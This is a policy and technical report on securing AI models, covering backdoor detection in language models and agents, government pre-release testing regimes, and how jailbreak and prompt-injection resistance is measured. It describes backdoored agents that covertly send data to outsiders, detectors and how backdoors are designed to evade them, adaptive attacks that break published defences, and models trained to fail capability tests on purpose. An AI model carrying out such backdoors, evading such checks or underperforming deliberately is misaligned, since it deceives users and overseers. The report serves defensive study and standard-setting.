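A backdoor in an agent may not show in its replies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 system date and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. The user gets the same answer either way. A bank that tested the agent in 2025 and read only its replies would have found nothing wrong, and even in 2026 it would have had to inspect the agent's actions to find the backdoor.

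### How detectors look for backdoors

Some detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that pushes the model towards the same output when added to many different prompts. This method, called trigger inversion, works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It takes a lot of computing power, especially for language models, because the number of possible phrases is enormous.

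BAIT, a method developed in the TrojAI programme, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. In a backdoored model, each word of that response strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many harmless prompts. Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, in which BAIT clearly outperformed adapted versions of five older methods. The planted responses in that test were fixed pieces of text, which BAIT is well suited to finding.

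Other detectors examine the weights without running the model. They look for statistical oddities, often by comparing the suspect model with models known to be clean. This is much easier if the bank has the original model that a second developer modified to make the suspect one, because it can then concentrate on what changed. But those changes include the ones the second developer made for legitimate reasons.

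In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the exact trigger from the weights in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, using two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then tested eight models trained to evade the method. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model, but no longer ranked first overall. Perfect results on ordinary backdoors may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows how the detector works and designs a backdoor to evade it.

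A detector can also inspect a model's internal activity, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these values and could usually tell when a backdoor was active, often by the model's fourth layer. However, they trained the classifiers on examples containing the trigger, and a bank would not have such examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that does not need the trigger. On one model whose trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method ranked deployment-related phrases highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so the result would give an investigator a useful lead but not proof.

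### The TrojAI results

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started TrojAI in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. Evaluators trained 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half of the models had backdoors. Competing teams developed detectors on one set of models, and NIST then ran the detectors without internet access on models the teams had not seen.

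The programme's main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best trigger-inversion detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 in most rounds on images and text, but 0.71 on models that classify network traffic. These are good rankings, but the bank cannot work out from ROC-AUC alone how many false alarms it would get at the threshold it uses.

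Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, but that round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Hu and colleagues pointed out that an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered most scores only slightly.

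Detectors also tended to work best on the round their developers had built them for. Some did well on one set of image classifiers but badly on the next, and changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, affected many detectors. This would be a serious problem for a bank, which usually does not know how a model was trained.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. Flagging one is a mistake if the bank is checking for sabotage, but not if it is checking whether the model is safe to use.

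The programme did not find a way to guarantee that a detected backdoor can be removed. Reese and colleagues also concluded that the size of today's language models and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. That conclusion seems a better guide to the leading models than the perfect scores on 12 small ones.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models whose weights anyone can download. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this material and picks out phrases that might be triggers. It then checks each phrase for signs of a backdoor, such as whether the model's attention concentrates on the phrase regardless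 of the rest of the prompt and whether the output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a high detection rate for a tool that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no alarms on all 13.

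According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It is less reliable when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, where the output differs each time. Triggers based on a topic are also hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only 1 of the 512 outputs sampled to look for leaked training data was related to a topic-based backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, could reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in toy examples but not in more realistic settings.

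### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest contractor keeps a secret key, which they can use to slightly change any rejected application so that the model approves it. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the contractor's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

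The first of their two main results applies to any classifier, as long as the bank can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input, and a valid signature changes the decision. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure. A bank that could inspect the weights might still notice the hidden check.

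In the second result, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot detect the backdoor. The contractor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and for a simple type of neural network with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as cryptographers widely believe.

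The second result does not cover today's large language models. Neither result shows that an attacker who can only poison some web pages could plant an undetectable backdoor, because both constructions need control over the model or its training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same case. Better detectors are therefore still worth having against data poisoning, but no standard can guarantee that testing the finished model will rule out every backdoor, regardless of who trained it.

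The bank has some options that do not depend on detecting the backdoor. The contractor could prove that it ran the agreed training method correctly, with random numbers that the bank supplied or could verify. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training, and it helps little if the bank is also paying the contractor to decide how to train the model. The bank could also add random noise to each input, which may destroy the small changes that activate the backdoor. However, the bank must know roughly how large those changes are, and a contractor who knows about the noise can design around it. A little further training may not remove the backdoor, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

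### Why rare backdoors produce mostly false alarms

Another difficulty is that most alarms may be false if backdoored models are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. These numbers are invented, and the true share of backdoored models is unknown. Of a million models on a hub, 100 would have backdoors, and the detector would find 90 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 clean models, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine.

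For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's rate was this low, its developers would have to run it on more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's official datasets contained about 10,000 clean models in total, spread over many tasks.

A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep 81 of the true finds, if the two made their mistakes independently. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. But a clean model with a natural shortcut might set off both detectors, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

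The bank is in a better position than the hub because it checks only a few models and may know something about each. If an unknown account has uploaded a modified copy of a famous model, the bank might estimate the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100. Nearly half of the alarms on such models would then be genuine. A detector that outputs a possible trigger is also more useful than one that gives only a score, since the bank can test the trigger. File scanners produce false alarms too, but an analyst can usually read the suspicious instruction and decide whether it is harmful.

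### What a standard can demand

A standard can require the bank to record a model's publisher, exact version, base model and declared datasets, and to treat missing information as a reason to check further or choose another model. The duty to verify the training data has to fall on the developer, who had access to it, because a standard cannot reasonably require the bank to verify data it has never seen.

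Requirements for files can be stricter still, because an assessor can easily check them. The simplest requirement is to accept only formats that contain no instructions, and to review any code that comes with the model. If the bank has to use a pickle file, a standard could require it to use a restricted loader, or to run several scanners and then load the file on an isolated machine. A file that a scanner cannot read should not count as passing.

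A standard can require a search for planted behaviour, but it can't guarantee that the search will find it. Re-running evaluations, as ETSI requires, is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so a standard could also require the bank to run a backdoor detector on any open-weight model that will have access to sensitive data or systems. The bank should then record which kinds of backdoor the detector can find, how many clean models the detector's developers tested it on, and whether anyone inspected the model's actions as well as its replies.

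The bank also needs protection against backdoors it fails to find, and the restrictions on a model's actions that the NCSC and CISA advise can also help here. In *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a backdoored chatbot with no tools or network access can give manipulated answers but cannot delete files by itself. Such restrictions would not help with the loan model, because approving the wrong loan is itself the damage. The bank should train such a model itself or use a contractor who can prove how it was trained.

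## Government testing before release

Governments that test models before release usually have different concerns from a bank, which wants to know whether a model is safe for its own use. American officials measure how much a model would help a hacker, British testers also try to break its safeguards, and Chinese regulators care mainly about what it tells its users. The three countries' tests also differ in who runs them, how long they may take, what counts as passing, and whether anyone can stop a release.

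### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, acts for the Department of War in this work, and CISA acts for Homeland Security.

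The benchmark tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model". As the order describes them, the tests measure the model's capabilities, not its safeguards, so a model with excellent safeguards could still be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

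The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. The phrase follows a passage about determining the threshold, so it could refer to setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use early access to secure their own systems. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. But the Congressional Research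 Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that holding sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The 30 days end when partners get the model. The public usually gets it later, so the delay to public release can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier proposal allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service is concerned that the review may be too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money and does not define a covered frontier model.

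The section ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The government uses the threshold to identify which models it wants to examine, and no provision specifies what officials should do if the results concern them.

The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves the powers that departments have under other laws. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who thought that officials were running a licensing scheme could not win a case by relying on the disclaimer alone.

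### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend software. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both versions to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

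Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, most of them its own less capable ones, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

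Before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The US government still acted against Anthropic afterwards, over a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt new releases by every leading developer, because nobody can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

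*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

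Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Officials could cite such a scale when they intervene, but the companies drafting it have an interest in where its thresholds are set.

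The legal basis for the order was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of confidential letter that tells a single company it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered all foreigners, but the rule it cited covers only military intelligence users from a short list of countries. Under export law, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. But people who use Fable only exchange text with it and never see the weights. Commerce's export bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

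Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. The *Review* rejects this argument because people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with a lot of effort, yet the export rules do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

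### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has published

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had made such a request to an American AI company before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model.

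*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had approved the participating companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which would not imply that the government had a veto. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected restrictions this severe. It accepted them as a short-term step but objected to making them permanent because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

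The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, and an official told Stanciuc (2026), for *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that it was complete and voluntary. But Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that know the rules can design their models and release plans around them, while smaller competitors have to guess what the rules are.

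The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, as Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the administration reached an agreement with the group. But by early November the administration was declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

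### The dispute over licensing

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, and explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's view, the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

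Some of the evidence comes from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes the same charge as critics on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), its paper, describes the order as establishing an involuntary preapproval system and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

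The government bases its position on the text. Section 3 disclaims licensing, a developer can decline to take part, and the export controls came from a different law. Just Security published an analysis soon after the signing arguing that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the export controls took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, and a company that has just lost its leading product has good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a court to rule.

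"Licensing" seems a fair description of OpenAI's case in June, when it held back a finished model until officials were satisfied. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because Commerce acted after the release and in response to a specific report, which is closer to a product recall. A normal licensing system would also have published criteria, a decision deadline and an appeals process, and developers have none of these. The known cases involve only two companies, so they don't show that smaller developers need approval.

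Many of the critics accept that the state should sometimes be able to stop a release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) faults the order for not making its framework mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Conner argues that without such limits, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

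### Separating the threshold from the verdict

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, or officials misread a result, nobody outside has the standing and expertise to notice. The objection depends on reading "such a determination" to cover both jobs. On a narrower reading, the director only designates models, but the NSA still helps build the benchmark.

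The Federation would remedy this by bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as third-party assessors. These centres already do AI and cyber security work for the agencies concerned, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none and a company that is turned down cannot tell why.

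An extra assessor would need money and time. The Federation considers the cost manageable, since these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because a second team would have to fit its work into the same 30 days or start before the model is finished. The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, would sponsor them, and a centre that depends on the department for income may hesitate to report that the department's benchmark is wrong. Even so, a second group with access to the classified material could catch technical mistakes that now go unchecked.

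### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release when developers agree to share them, which no law requires. Its testers look for dangerous abilities and try to break safeguards, as they did with Fable 5. The institute has no fixed review period or published pass mark, and it cannot delay a launch, whatever it finds.

This design depends entirely on access, which became uncertain in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Kelly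 writes that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared.

The reported request was only to delay sharing, but a delay could mean that British testers receive the model only when the public does. That would defeat the purpose of testing before release, because anyone could already exploit the problems the testers were looking for. The official also described a settled policy, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that is supposed to be optional.

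### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator can keep a service off the market, and the rules set no time limit for its review. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes this power as a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what content those products may produce, and warns that US government vetting could develop in the same direction.

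Companies prepare the assessment using the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cyber security standards committee issued in February 2024, and it broadly keeps that document's approach. The 2024 document set these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
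|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

A provider registering now would have to check these figures against the 2025 text. The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

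The provider, or a contractor it hires, writes the questions, runs the tests and submits the results. The regulator can then try the service. The minimum sample is 1,000 answers, and a model could pass with 100 of them unacceptable.

Nearly all of this concerns content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks that the questions must cover. Eight involve breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are infringements of people's rights, including privacy, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services. None concerns hacking ability or theft of the model. Providers also have some ordinary security duties, which have no pass marks. They must separate the training environment from the running service, watch for malicious inputs, audit their code and keep backups. The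 scores are also little guide to jailbreak resistance, because most users who ask a forbidden question directly are not trying very hard to get an answer.

### The three designs compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies | AI Security Institute | Provider or contractor; regulator can test again |
| For what | Hacking ability | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Mostly the content of answers |
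| For how long | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Pass mark | Classified threshold for designation; none known for release | None published | Published percentages |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order; Commerce used export law | None | Regulator can refuse registration |

China has the clearest pass marks and the strongest power to block a release, but its tests cover little that would matter to a bank worried about attackers. The American benchmark targets a serious security risk, though outsiders cannot tell how well it measures it.

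### Secret and published tests

Tests should be kept secret mainly because developers can train a model on questions they have seen. On most tests this would raise the score, but under the American order a developer might prefer a low score, since a model below the threshold avoids designation and the review that follows. The developer could train the model to fail the known tasks while leaving its hacking ability otherwise intact. If the tasks include working methods for breaking into real software, publishing them could also help attackers.

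Test questions are hard to keep secret over many tests. If the agency sends them to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them. The agency would have to either run the model on its own machines, which requires a copy of the weights, or rely on the developer's promise not to look. It would also have to keep writing new questions.

Secrecy lets mistakes last longer. A benchmark can underestimate a model because the testers used the model clumsily, or overestimate its danger because weaker models can do the same things. Anthropic was able to raise the second possibility about Fable only after seeing the evidence. At first the government had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. In a statement that Marcus published, Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the records case, said that secret criteria invite corruption and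 lead to errors that openness would prevent.

An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish other information about its tests. The TrojAI evaluators hid their test models from the competing teams but later published the results, including the failures. An agency testing for hacking ability could publish the kinds of skill it measures, how it scores them, how much the scores vary between runs, and how a developer can challenge a result. The case for withholding the exact threshold is stronger, because a developer who knew it could aim just below it.

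China, by contrast, publishes the pass marks and lets the provider write the questions, so the only party with a reason to cheat knows the test in advance. The regulator's own checks are the main protection against providers choosing easy questions.

Agencies could also publish test questions once they stop using them. Outside researchers could then run the questions on models the government had already judged and see whether they reached the same verdict. For hacking tasks, agencies would have to wait until software makers had fixed the flaws involved.

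## Measuring how well a model resists attack

ETSI's standard tells developers to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but a tester cannot pass or fail a model on that phrase alone. Someone first has to decide what counts as an attack, how long attackers may keep trying, and how many successes are too many. Two testers who make different choices can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

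### What a test has to specify

Three recent tests show how far these decisions can differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same ready-made jailbreaks against leading commercial models in summer 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which attackers adjust to the model's replies over several turns.

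| | Nasr and colleagues | Timm and colleagues | OpenAI, multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | 12 defences, each with a model | Commercial models through their APIs | Bare model, without production filters |
| Attacker's goal | As in each defence's original paper | Answers to 360 harmful requests | Harmful assistance |
| Access | From full weights to text only | Text only | Text only |
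| Budget | Deliberately large | 1,500 attacks, fixed in advance | Varies, reported as n attempts |
| Judge | Automated scoring, then people | Three automated scores, checked against human labels | Scored by how far a reply could help someone do harm |
| Measure | Attack success rate | Number of universal jailbreaks and cost of finding one | Share of cases in which the model withstands all n attempts |

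OpenAI switched off its filters to measure how well the model's own training had worked. A bank that uses the API gets the filters as well, so it should look for results that include them. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it gets no filters, so a score that depended on them doesn't apply. A higher reasoning level generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest level, so a customer who picks a cheaper setting may get a system that is easier to jailbreak than the one tested.

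An attack's goal has to be specific enough for a tester to recognise success. FAR.AI's 360 requests are split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are plainly harmful and half are technical. Two outside experts rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense and whether someone could pass it off as innocent. For prompt injection, the goal is usually an action, such as sending a customer's data to an outsider, and a tester can check the system's logs to see whether it happened.

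Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the weights and observe everything inside the model, see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or see only the finished text. Testers of an open-weight model should assume the first, since anyone can download the weights. Davies (2025), who heads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

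Knowledge of how a defence works is a separate kind of access. One defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions to detect whether hidden instructions are steering it. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95 per cent of the time with it. Withholding the design from testers therefore makes a defence look better than it is. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI gave the US testing centre CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI wrote helped the team understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released version.

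Budgets vary widely. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is more than 50 times the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI estimates an attacker would need to find one with its toolkit. Budgets also include expert time, which is often the scarcest resource. Bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders for each jailbreak they report, are hard to interpret because nobody counts the hours of the people who tried and gave up.

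The measured success rate can depend as much on the judge, which decides whether each attack worked, as on the attacker. FAR.AI used a language model to score each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details, and counted a success only if all three scores were high enough. Timm and colleagues then compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The judge counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones.

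Those error rates limit what the test can show. If the 2.3 per cent held for refusals in general, a model that refused every request would still appear to fail 2.3 per cent of the time, so this judge alone could not confirm a success rate below 1 per cent. The judge's misses, in contrast, make attacks look less effective. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 per cent of the requests in a domain, and in biology the judge missed 33 per cent of real successes. An attack that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67 per cent on average, below the threshold. The test did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between attacks. But the misses still weaken the evidence from its finding of none for Grok 4.5 in that domain.

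Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could fool automated judges outright, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed, the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once, or something in between. In an early round of tests by the British institute, models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers repeated the same attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If one success in five attempts was enough to count, a model could score 90 per cent even though only 37 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Definitions of a universal jailbreak also differ. Davies defines one as a method that gets a user through a whole harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, which is harder to achieve than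 getting answers to three quarters of a list of separate questions.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same attacks, prepared in advance, on every model. It costs little to run and is easy to repeat. But developers can train on the same or similar attacks, and real attackers can keep going after trying everything on a prepared list. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and changes approach after each failure.

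Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attacker:

- a program that uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would bring the output closer to the attacker's goal
- a language model that proposes attacks and learns by reinforcement from the results
- a search program that keeps the most promising attempts and varies them
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

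For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed. Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their own papers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences add reminders to the prompt about which instructions to trust. Against these, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

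People did best. On a subset of scenarios, the human competitors together succeeded in every one, while the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, but it suggests that a test with no human attackers will miss weaknesses.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable between defences, because they tested each one with the method of its original paper, so the filter at 71 per cent is not necessarily stronger than a defence at 95 per cent. They also chose not to measure how much effort each break took, arguing that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. That is reasonable for research, but a standard has to deal with attackers who have limited time and money. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are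 useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The same gap appears with GPT-5.5, a leading commercial model. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak for it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers at the British institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests. However, FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target, because they cost too much to run across so many requests. One of these is the institute's own Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the institute describes as generating universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

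Fixed tests can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its fixed set from prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on it than GPT-6 Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training. A standard could require this sensible precaution.

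### How long the leading models hold out

The time experts need to jailbreak a model is probably the most informative measure for the best-defended models, because it can still be measured when every model eventually fails. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The time also depends on the subject of the request. In one comparison, it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

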